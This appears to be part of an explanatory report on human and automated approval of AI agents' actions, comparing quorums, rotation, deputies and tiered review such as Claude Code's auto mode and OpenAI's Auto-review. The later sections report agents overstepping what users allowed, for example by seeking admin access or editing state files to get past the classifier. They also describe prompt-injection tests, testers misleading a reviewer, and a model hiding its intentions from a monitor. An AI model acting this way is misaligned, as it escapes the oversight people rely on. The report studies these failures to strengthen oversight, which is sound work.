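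The co-pilots in this study were weak second approvers. Only the pilot pressed the buttons, so no action required the co-pilot's consent, and the co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to do at the same time. A quorum in which both had to approve might have done better. But a company that asks a busy manager to be the second approver alongside their normal job creates conditions similar to those in this experiment.

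Skitka also cites a study of social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. People watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Recording who approved what, and testing each approver separately, should make approvers less tempted to leave the work to others.

### Three signers and one false screen at Bybit

A quorum protects against one corrupt approver or one stolen password, because the attacker still needs someone else's approval. Attackers can get around it, as they did in the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025. They took over $1.4 billion, according to *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025).

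Bybit kept the money in a cold wallet, which stores cryptocurrency offline, and at least three people had to sign before any of it could move. The signers used a web interface from a supplier called Safe. The security firm Sygnia found that hackers had apparently taken over a Safe developer's computer and inserted code aimed specifically at Bybit's signers, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. The interface showed the signers what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet, as NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* explains.

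If each of three signers had an independent 5 per cent chance of falling for a deception, all three would do so once in 8,000 attempts. At Bybit the errors were, in THERP's terms, completely dependent, because everyone relied on the same screen. One false display was enough to deceive them all, and ten more signers using that screen would have made no difference.

The remedy is to give approvers different routes to the facts. One could approve in the usual interface while another checks the recipient and effect of the transaction on a separate device, with software from a different supplier. Using different kinds of checker may help for the same reason. A barcode scanner's reading of a drug label, for example, isn't affected by anyone's expectation that the label is right. In a study of 12 rural hospitals that Koyama and colleagues review, 9 of 10 drug errors reached patients despite a double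 check, compared with 4 of 12 where staff scanned barcodes. However, these numbers are tiny, and the reviewers rated the study as poor.

### Hawaii's false missile alert

On 13 January 2018, people across Hawaii received a false official warning of an incoming ballistic missile. Wiley (2018) described the events for the US communications regulator, the FCC, in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*.

A supervisor at the state's emergency agency had started an unannounced drill at a change of shift by playing a recorded message over the phone. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but also contained the sentence "This is not a drill." Three officers heard it on a speakerphone. The officer at the alert terminal said in a written statement that they heard only "This is not a drill" and believed the threat was real. The officer chose the live alert from a menu and clicked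 "yes" when the software asked for confirmation. Other officers in the room understood that it was an exercise.

The confirmation prompt was a kind of second approval, but the same person gave it, under the same mistaken belief. Requiring a colleague's approval would probably have stopped the alert. The officers had heard the same recording but understood it differently, so their errors were far from completely dependent.

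Hawaii's emergency management agency had not required a second officer to confirm a missile alert, according to the FCC's final report, as quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. Hawaii's own review, *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (Hara, 2018), says that not all shifts required two people and that the software had no feature to enforce a two-person rule. After the false alert, the agency decided that two officers must sign in with their own credentials and validate every alert and test. Hara reported five weeks later that work with the software supplier on this feature was half complete.

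A two-person rule can delay a real warning, and a real missile would leave only minutes to warn people. Slow correction of the false alert was also a problem. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones and broadcasters, mainly because it had never prepared one. Staff had to discuss what type of message to use, agree on it with the federal emergency agency and then write the text. An organisation that requires more approvals before an action also needs a quick way to stop or correct it.

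### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act sets a quorum for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. In the European Commission's text, a deployer may not act on a system's identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, this rule does not apply yet.

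According to *Recital 73* of the Act, the requirement exists because a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person concerned. The two people may work for different organisations, and one may be the system's operator. An automatic log of their separate verifications may be enough, and the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay.

The requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at a border, so this wide exception may leave some of the people with the most to lose from an error with only one human check.

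"Separately" rules out a single joint confirmation, but the article doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first person's answer. Two successive clicks on the same suggested match might appear in the log as separate confirmations even if the first answer primed the second person.

### Several to approve, any one to stop

Article 14 requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act separately requires that overseers be able to disregard a system's output or halt the system, and it doesn't require a second person's agreement for either. A company can likewise require several people to approve an action but let any one of them stop it. This suits payments, where a needless stop usually costs far less than a mistaken approval.

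Suppose the company has three approvers, requires two approvals, and lets any of the three block a request. Every available approver reviews each request before it runs. With the error rates used earlier, this gate would let through about 1.6 per cent of dangerous requests if errors were independent, and enough approvers would be available 97.2 per cent of the time. Requiring approval from both of two approvers would let through 4 per cent, and both would be available only 81 per cent of the time. Three inattentive approvers with the testers' catch rate would stop about 36 per cent of dangerous requests if any of them could block one, compared with 5 per cent under a simple two-of-three vote.

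The drawback is more needless refusals. If each approver wrongly refuses a tenth of safe requests, about a quarter of them would get at least one refusal, or 60 a day instead of 24. That would be intolerable for routine invoices, and colleagues would soon press the approvers to stop objecting. For half a dozen unusual payments a day, it would mean one or two extra phone calls.

Many more people can be allowed to stop an action than to approve it. A warehouse worker who knows that a delivery never arrived could block the invoice without being able to authorize payments. At Überlingen, the controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but couldn't reach the one person entitled to act. Letting more people stop an action doesn't help a thief steal, but it does make it easier for a malicious or careless colleague to delay work.

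Stopping an action is not always the safe choice, because blocking a request to disconnect a server can help an intruder. In Hawaii, a mistaken "all clear" during a real attack could have been deadly, so letting one person cancel an alert would also have been risky. For each kind of action, the company therefore has to decide which mistake would be harder to undo and require extra approvals for the choice that could lead to it. It might require one approval to disconnect a server and two to reconnect it.

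A rule that lets any one approver stop an action must also specify who can lift the stop. If the two people who approved the action can overrule the objector, the arrangement is a two-of-three vote again. If nobody can, one stubborn approver can block a supplier's payment indefinitely. One workable compromise is to lift a stop only after someone who has not yet voted investigates the objection and records new evidence, such as the result of a call to the supplier on a known number.

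## Rotation, deputies and shared queues

Under a quorum, several people review the same request. A company can instead divide the requests among several people, so that each request still needs only one approval. This can take three different forms, though people often call all of them "rotation".

In a rotation, people take turns as the sole approver, switching on a schedule or after a set number of requests. A deputy has the approver's powers but uses them only when the approver is away. In a shared queue, several approvers work at once, and whoever is free takes the next request.

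| | Delay | Absence | Fatigue | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | No help, since one person still does all the work at any moment | Helps if the schedule covers every hour | Helps if rest restores attention | Little help |
| Deputy | No help while the approver is at work | Helps | Helps only by covering breaks | No help, and adds a second target |
| Shared queue | Helps | Helps if the people present can keep up | Helps, since each person sees fewer requests | No help, and adds more targets |

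With rotation, deputies or a shared queue, an attacker still has to deceive only one person per request. Rotation makes it harder to study that person in advance, but only if outsiders can't find out the schedule.

### Two approvers and 36 requests an hour

A lone approver who can decide 40 requests an hour and receives 36 takes 15 minutes on average to answer each one. Rotation doesn't change this. If a second, equally fast approver takes requests from the same list, the pair can decide 80 an hour, and each is busy for a share ρ = 36/80 = 0.45 of the time. Under the same assumptions as the single-approver formula, the mean time to a decision is

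W = (1/μ) × 1/(1 − ρ²)

Here 1/μ is the 90-second review time, so W = 1.5/(1 − 0.2025), or about 1.9 minutes, of which 23 seconds is waiting. With a lone approver, 37 per cent of requests took more than 15 minutes, compared with about 1 in 8,000 for the pair. A fail-open gate with a 15-minute limit would therefore rarely let a request run unreviewed while both approvers are at work.

Most of the improvement comes from the extra capacity, not from sharing a list. If each approver had a separate list and received 18 requests an hour, the mean time to a decision would be 60/(40 − 18), or 2.7 minutes. That is about 50 seconds longer than with a shared list, because one approver could be idle while the other had a backlog. The delay may be worth accepting if separate lists let the company send payments to someone who understands payments and server commands to an engineer.

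The second approver costs another salary, and both people are idle for more than half the day. If a manager fills that time with other work, approvals will be somewhat slower.

### Deputies

If one of the two approvers goes to lunch, the other can still decide requests slightly faster than they arrive. A deputy provides similar cover for less money. If the approver and deputy are each available 90 per cent of the time, and their absences are independent, at least one is available 99 per cent of the time. But colleagues in the same office share public holidays and sleep at the same hours, so the true figure is probably lower.

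The software also has to recognise when the approver is absent. A calendar entry covers holidays but not sudden illness. Passing requests to the deputy after a time limit covers both, but it also happens when the approver is just busy. At 36 requests an hour, a 15-minute limit would send the deputy more than a third of the requests at first, so the deputy would in effect become a second approver.

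A deputy who rarely steps in may not know the suppliers or may find that their own access has expired. One day on duty every fortnight would keep the deputy in practice and reveal access problems before an emergency.

### The vigilance decrement

Rotation rests on the idea that people become less attentive the longer they work. The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested this in experiments published in 1948, prompted by wartime concern about radar operators who missed signals. Participants watched a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and had to respond when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed about a sixth of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter in the second, and the miss rate rose little after that.

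Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) describes two main explanations. In resource theory, sustained attention uses up a limited mental supply, so detection should fall faster when people are busy. In underload theory, the cause is monotony, so detection should fall faster when little is happening.

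Airport baggage screening is a better comparison for approvals than watching a clock, because screeners search a complicated image and make a decision. There is also a lot of field data, because airports record how many planted threat images screeners find.

Buser and colleagues describe an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez. When screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, they found 94 per cent of the planted threats at first, 92 per cent after 20 minutes and 87 per cent after 30. At slower rates their performance held steady.

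Buser and colleagues then ran a four-month trial at another airport. They randomly assigned screeners to sessions of up to 60 minutes or the usual 20, and analysed those who completed enough sessions, 22 in the first group and 19 in the second. The two groups found almost the same share of planted threats, 85.5 and 85.7 per cent, and detection fell with time only when the workload was high. However, screeners in the first group could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged only 35 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who have to continue for an hour.

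The screeners also became faster over time and sent fewer bags for a manual search. Neither of the older theories predicts this combination. Buser and colleagues favour a newer one, in which people unconsciously save effort by searching less. An approver whose performance declined in this way would look more efficient, because they would answer requests faster and refuse fewer of them.

*Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger analysis, covering 642,035 planted threats and 1,482 screeners, who usually worked for about 20 minutes at a time. Detection fell slightly with time on task, and fell faster under a high workload, but differences between screeners mattered far more. The model's estimated detection rate was about 92 per cent for a screener one standard deviation above average and about 80 per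 cent for one equally far below. Working one standard deviation longer than average lowered detection by less than half a percentage point.

### The dispute over decision fatigue

The best-known evidence that people decide worse after many decisions comes from Israeli parole hearings. In 2011, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported that the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65 per cent to nearly zero within each session and recovered after a food break. Their data covered 1,112 rulings, according to *Judicial breakfast as an external factor in judicial decision making in courts*.

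Critics soon offered other explanations. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard pointed out that the order of cases was not random, and that prisoners without a lawyer, who were less likely to get parole, usually came last in a session. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after accounting for legal representation. In 2016, Glöckner used simulations to show that part of the drop could arise if judges avoided starting long cases just before a break, since favourable rulings take longer.

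Studies in other fields also report patterns that look like decision fatigue. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites research in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics, and more opioids for back pain, later in the day. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts, which became less accurate on days when analysts issued many of them. Such studies can't easily rule out that the later cases differed from the earlier ones. For example, analysts may start with the companies they know best.

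In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) criticise much of this literature for looking for patterns in old data without first committing to a hypothesis. They found no sign of decision fatigue in judgements by staff at a national telephone service for medical advice. This is good evidence against a large, universal effect, but weaker evidence about approvers, because approval requests are much more alike than the problems callers describe.

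For a parole board, refusing leaves things as they are, but an approver's easiest answer is usually yes. Any shift toward the easiest answer, like the one in Israel, would therefore make an approval gate more permissive.

### How long a shift should be

These studies don't support any particular time limit. European rules limit continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes, but Buser and colleagues say this limit didn't come from research on baggage screening, and an airport security expert told them it was probably based on vigilance experiments. They suggest 30 to 40 minutes would be feasible.

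How that applies to approvals depends on whether attention declines with time or with the number of decisions. At 5.4 images a minute, a screener sees 216 images in 40 minutes. An approver who gets 30 requests an hour sees 20 in that time and needs more than seven hours to reach 216.

Anthropic's experiment with testers is a more direct, though uncertain, guide to the effect of rotation. At the catch rates assumed earlier, 17 per cent for the first 50 requests and 5 per cent after that, one person handling all 240 requests catches 7.5 per cent of the dangerous ones. If time off duty fully restores attention, two people handling 120 each would catch 10 per cent, and a fresh person every 50 requests would catch 17 per cent. Changing reviewers every 50 requests therefore more than doubles the catch rate but still lets through five out of six dangerous requests, because rotation can only restore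 people to the catch rate they have when fresh.

Breaks may still be worthwhile for the approvers' sake. In *Effects of time on task, breaks, and target prevalence on screener performance*, Buser and colleagues found that security officers' detection did not decline over an hour, with or without breaks, but they also cite an experiment in which screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress.

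A company could start with shifts of about 50 requests and adjust their length using planted requests. If it ran one shift a day, with five planted requests early and five late, it would take about four weeks to reliably detect a fall in the catch rate from 60 per cent early in the shift to 40 per cent late. Mitchell and colleagues, who recommend rotation, also suggest treating missed test items as a sign that someone needs a break.

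### Handing over unfinished work

Every change of approver risks losing information. Suppose an approver doubts a new account number on an invoice and leaves the supplier a message just before going off duty. Unless the approver passes this on, the next approver sees an ordinary invoice.

The I-PASS study (Starmer et al., 2014) gives some idea of how large this risk is. The researchers trained junior doctors in children's medicine at nine hospitals to hand over patients in a fixed format. The doctor going off duty said how ill the patient was, summarized the case, listed the tasks still to do and described what might go wrong. The doctor coming on duty then repeated the main points back.

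Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23 per cent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100. Spoken handovers took no longer than before. The study compared the hospitals before and after the training, without a separate control group, so other changes may have contributed. But harm that the doctors could not have prevented stayed about the same, which makes a general change in patients or record-keeping a less likely explanation.

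If the training caused the whole fall, poor handovers had been causing at least 5.7 errors per 100 admissions. Handovers as a whole may cause more, since even a good one loses some information. An approver has less to pass on than a doctor, mainly doubts about open requests and the reasons for recent refusals. Five shifts a day would mean four handovers, which would take 40 minutes of staff time if each took two people five minutes.

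Approvers who share a queue can miss context even without a handover. If a fraudster splits a large payment into three small ones and the software assigns each at random to one of two approvers, there is only a one-in-four chance that the same person sees all three. The software could instead send every request about a given supplier to the same approver, but some requests would then wait longer.

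### Uneven standards and lenient approvers

Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and judge the same 125 agent actions. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one 45, so the outcome for at least 42 actions, about a third, would depend on which of the two reviewed them. Agreement among all three was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Human colleagues with shared training may agree more often, especially on less borderline actions.

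Colleagues who notice such differences can seek out a lenient approver. Suppose three approvers refuse dangerous requests 90, 80 and 50 per cent of the time. If the software assigns each request at random and the decision is final, 27 per cent of dangerous requests get through. If the requester can choose the most lenient approver, 50 per cent get through. If the requester can try all three in turn until one approves, 64 per cent get through, assuming the decisions are independent.

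When approvers rotate, a requester can wait for a more lenient approver's shift. An agent can also get a refused action approved without planning to exploit these differences, if it resubmits the request and someone else reviews it. The software can prevent this by returning a resubmitted request to the person who refused it, or at least by showing the new approver the earlier refusal and the reason for it. The company can find out whose standards differ by giving all its approvers the same planted requests.

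### Assigning requests by skill, workload and fatigue

Some differences between approvers are useful, because one may be better at reviewing payments and another at reviewing server commands. In a field called "learning to defer", researchers train software to decide which cases a model should handle and which should go to a person.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, propose DeCCaF, a method for assigning possible fraud cases to reviewers. One model estimates how likely a case is to be fraud. Another estimates how likely each reviewer is to judge that case correctly, based on past decisions for which the right answer is known. Training gives more weight to costlier mistakes. The software then looks for the way to assign a batch of cases, such as a day's work, that gives the most expected correct decisions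 while keeping everyone within their workload limit. Without the limits, a reviewer who was best at everything would get every case, which would bring back the single-approver design.

The researchers tested DeCCaF on computer-generated bank account applications, with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts. They report that it reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4 per cent on average. In the two scenarios that used their main assumption about costs, it did about 15 and 9 per cent better than random assignment. In one of the six scenarios, it was not clearly better than random assignment.

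A company would struggle to collect enough data to train such a system. Each simulated analyst had a record of about 2,900 decisions, and in half the scenarios that would include more than 300 frauds. An approver who handles 120 requests a day would make 2,900 decisions in five weeks, but only about 24 would involve dangerous requests, and the company might never discover some of those. Alves and colleagues also warn that the best reviewer may get the hardest cases and so appear to perform badly. They suggest regularly assigning some cases at random to compare people fairly.

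DeCCaF doesn't account for a reviewer becoming tired. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, address this with a method called FALCON, which chooses between an AI model and one person for each case. They assume that the person improves briefly while warming up and then declines. After n cases, accuracy in the declining phase is

accuracy = b + (p − b)/(1 + e^(k(n − m)))

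Here p is the person's peak accuracy, b is the lowest level it falls to, m is the number of cases at which accuracy is halfway between p and b, and k sets how steeply it falls. With p = 1, b = 0.7, k = 0.1 and m = 37.5, accuracy is 85 per cent around the 38th case and about 70 per cent by the 80th.

FALCON learns by trial and error in simulated sessions, with a reward for each correct answer and limits on how many cases go to the person. Since each case adds to the person's fatigue, it can help to reserve the person's reviews for cases the AI model is likely to get wrong.

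The researchers tested FALCON on four collections of images, including everyday objects and tissue samples. Its accuracy, averaged over different divisions of work between the AI and a simulated person, was 0.9 to 3 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method. The advantage grew to 5 points on one collection when the simulated person tired quickly and the software had trained on that pattern. If the simulated person stayed accurate throughout, dividing the work brought no gain over leaving it all to one of them.

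These tests used simulated people. In one test, Zhang and colleagues modelled fatigue with a curve from real radiologists, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78 to 66 per cent over 100 mammogram readings. FALCON also treats every case as equally tiring and leaves out recovery within a session, so a company can't use it to decide how long a break should last. A simpler rule, which needs no training data, is to send each request to the approver who knows that field, and to a qualified colleague once that person reaches a set limit.

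## Tiered delegation: deciding which requests reach a person

Sending each request to someone who knows the field still means that people read all 240 a day. Tiered delegation reduces that number by letting rules, software or junior staff settle some requests, so that only certain kinds reach a given person. The company in the worked example could set up four tiers:

| Tier | What it settles | Example |
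|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Actions that are always or never acceptable | Allow looking up a supplier's address; block turning off the payment log |
| Automated reviewer | Actions that no rule covers but a model can compare with the colleague's instruction | A payment that matches an order and a known account |
| First-line person | Unusual actions with limited consequences | A small first payment to a new supplier |
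| Senior person or quorum | Actions that could do large or lasting damage | Deleting a live database |

A request starts with the fixed rules and moves up a tier only when the current one cannot settle it. Fixed rules give the same answer however the agent words its request, but they cover only the patterns someone anticipated. An automated reviewer can judge unfamiliar actions, though it will sometimes be wrong.

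When a tier flags a request as suspicious, it can block the action or pass the request up for a decision. That choice can matter more than the reviewer's accuracy.

### Reversibility, stakes and uncertainty

How far up a request should go depends on reversibility, possible damage and how likely the action is to be wrong. A rough rule combines the three. Sending a request to a person is worthwhile if

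p × L × c > r

Here p is the probability that the request is dangerous, L is the irreversible loss, c is the approver's catch rate and r is the cost of the review. In the worked example, p is 1/120 and r is €1.50, for 90 seconds of an approver's time at €60 an hour. An approver who catches 60 per cent of dangerous requests is then worth consulting when the possible loss exceeds €300. For an approver who catches 13.6 per cent, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the threshold is about €1,300. The rule leaves out the harm from delays and needless refusals, and the effect of each review on the approver's attention to the next one.

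Stakes and reversibility are fairly easy to write into rules because they depend largely on the kind of action. Vorwerck describes an engineering manager at the health technology company Garner Health who lets auto mode handle most work but has configured it not to approve messages to other people, which are hard to take back once sent.

Meta sorts code changes by risk on a much larger scale. *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the company's software has reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000 of them. The merged changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of changes that people reviewed. The software presumably merged the safest changes and left the risky ones to people, so the lower rate doesn't mean that it reviews code fifty times better. It does suggest that software can pick out many changes that need little human attention.

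Uncertainty is harder to use, because software can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Yan built a program in which a language model labels an agent's tools by what they can do, such as spending money or deleting something. If a user had banned one kind of action, the program would have failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools that could perform it. Passing low-confidence labels to the user reduced this to 11 per cent, but raised unnecessary interventions from 4 to 7 per cent. The remaining mistakes were in high-confidence labels, so this check did not catch them.

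### Auto mode step by step

Claude Code's auto mode combines fixed rules with an automated reviewer. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it handles an action as follows:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as reading files or searching text, run at once. So do actions covered by the user's own narrow allow rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect and undo them with version control, which keeps earlier versions.
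3. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project, goes to a classifier. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it raises no objection, the action runs.
4. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage reasons through the same information before deciding.
5. If the second stage also objects, the software blocks the action and gives the agent the reason. It tells the agent to find a safer approach and not to work around the block.
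6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software turns to the user. If the agent is running in the background with no way to ask, the software ends the session.

Auto mode ignores any allow rule that would permit almost anything, such as one that lets the agent run any Python program. Otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This keeps the agent from arguing for approval and hostile instructions on a web page from reaching the classifier. It also removes useful context. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

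The classifier also must decide whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action serves the user's goal. Anthropic reports that an agent inside the company was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data but tried to use a role with full administrative control, and auto mode stopped it.

### What the classifier misses

In tests Anthropic published in March 2026, the full system blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic employees' work. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. It could also be higher for less noticeable actions, because the 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

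The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of overreaching ones. The second stage greatly reduced the false alarms but also released about one in nine of the overreaching actions that the first had caught.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, an agent asked to "clean up" a proposed code change might overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action.

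Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report much worse results from an independent test in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 prompts in which the user's goal was clear but the target, extent or risk of the work was not, and judged 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0 per cent of the actions it should have stopped.

Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier, because they were edits to project files. When an agent lacked the usual command for a cleanup task, it often edited a file that recorded the system's state, which had the same effect. Auto mode missed 92.9 per cent of the dangerous actions in such tasks. Among the 160 actions the classifier checked, it still missed 70.3 per cent of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the acceptable ones.

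Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts the 17 per cent figure, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. They also tested the system in April, before Anthropic strengthened it. A company whose staff give agents vague instructions should still expect a catch rate well below the advertised rate.

### Later tests and flagged sessions

The AI safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught.

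Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file are meant to take over the agent. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Claude models with no permission checks, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. Willison would like more independent confirmation, since Anthropic commissioned the test.

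Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained harm that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

These users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the gap may partly reflect differences in their work. Anthropic advises users to check changes to live infrastructure by hand, and those who follow that advice would put more of the risky work in the manual group. The comparison also excludes harm in sessions that the safety systems did not flag.

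### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, instead works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the internet. Most actions inside the sandbox run without review. Requests to go beyond those limits would normally go to the user, but in Auto-review mode a second model judges them. According to OpenAI's documentation, this mode changes the reviewer without giving Codex additional permissions.

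*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

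OpenAI's Auto-review denied 90.3 per cent of overreaching actions in tests with invented cases. The figure for Anthropic's auto mode is 83 per cent, but it comes from real cases, so the two can't be compared to tell which system is safer. In the Trajectory Labs test, Auto-review reduced the success rate of attacks on the model GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent. OpenAI released a new version shortly before Anthropic published those results.

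Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands. They also say Auto-review does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox.

### Block or refer

Suppose an automated reviewer recognises 89 per cent of dangerous requests, as auto mode did with the testers' commands. If it blocks them, it stops 89 per cent. If it refers them to a person who refuses 13.6 per cent of them, the two together stop 0.89 × 0.136, or about 12 per cent. That is slightly worse than having the same person review everything, because the person never sees the 11 per cent that the automated reviewer missed.

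The worked example has 1,200 requests a week, ten of them dangerous. If the software also flags 0.4 per cent of safe requests, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Requests the approver reads each week | Dangerous requests stopped, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Approver reviews everything and refuses 13.6% of dangerous requests | 1,200 | 1.4 |
| Software refers what it flags; approver refuses 13.6% of dangerous requests | 14 | 1.2 |
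| Software refers what it flags; approver refuses 60% of dangerous requests | 14 | 5.3 |
| Software blocks what it flags | 0 | 8.9 |

Even a perfect approver would stop no more harmful requests than blocking everything the software flags. However, a person can approve safe requests that the software flagged by mistake, about five a week in this case. At the false-alarm rate that Ji and colleagues found with ambiguous tasks, blocking would hold up about 380 safe requests a week, more than a company would be likely to tolerate. Blocking therefore suits actions that the software rarely misjudges, or that would do far more damage than a delay.

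Nuro has used both designs. According to Vorwerck, the engineer Kai Zhou built a filter that approved the routine 90 per cent of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person through the company's chat system. Zhou dropped it when auto mode arrived.

Auto mode's decisions are not always final either. When it blocks an action, the agent may ask the user for permission, so users can reverse some of the blocks behind the 89 per cent. After three blocks in a row, the software asks the user to decide, and the user may approve actions much more readily than the classifier. Anthropic has made an exception for actions such as sending secrets to an outside service, which the classifier should never approve. To do this, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

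A company could require new evidence before anyone lifts a block, as it might for an objection under a quorum. Finding that evidence takes more effort than clicking "approve".

### Yan's study of rules that say "ask"

The 13.6 per cent figure may be too pessimistic for a person who sees only flagged requests. In the example, about two-thirds of the 14 requests would be dangerous, so the approver would have good reason to be suspicious. Yan's experiment with 113 people, run in August 2026, partly tests this.

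One group decided on all 18 of the agent's actions, including seven that the user had not asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. For a second group, a model had allowed eight actions in advance and referred the other ten to them, including all seven unrequested ones. A third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. All other actions ran automatically.

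| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Unwanted actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The model in the second group asked for approval of ten actions, including all seven unwanted ones. Participants still approved 46.1 per cent of the unwanted actions. They did no better than people who saw all 18 actions, so seeing a higher share of unwanted requests did not make them noticeably more careful. Blocking all ten actions automatically would have stopped the seven unwanted ones, along with three that the user needed.

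The people who wrote rules got the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95 per cent interval 8.1 to 32.1). Their 14.5-point gap from the second group was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

The main reason was that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "never" for only 16. The "ask" rules prompted them about 199 unwanted actions, and they approved 133. Another 15 unwanted actions ran automatically under "allow" rules. In the private information category, "never" would have blocked every unwanted action without blocking any necessary ones, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

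Rule-writers approved 66.8 per cent of the unwanted actions they saw, more than either other group, and the study does not establish why. People who disliked a kind of action could ban it, so the prompts went to the more permissive participants. That cannot be the whole explanation, because rule-writers also blocked less even when automatic blocks are counted. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already been careful. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

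Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them. No participant's real money or messages were at risk, and people might write stricter rules after using an agent for months. Still, a company that puts "ask" between "allow" and "never" has not necessarily chosen a cautious middle option. Yan suggests showing people which actions a rule would send back to them, and offering narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient.

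### Drug alerts ranked by severity

Hospitals have also tried sorting warnings so that the serious ones stand out. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals that used the same service to detect drug interactions, but only one ranked its alerts by severity. According to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, clinicians accepted 100 per cent of the most severe alerts at that hospital and 34 per cent at the other.

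Software that did not let clinicians proceed would produce a figure of exactly 100 per cent, so the result may be due more to blocking than to ranking. With only two hospitals, differences in staff or patients could also have contributed. Acceptance also does not guarantee that patients benefit, as the blocked antibiotic orders in Philadelphia showed.

### One or two readers for a mammogram

The best evidence for sorting comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to two kinds of breast screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

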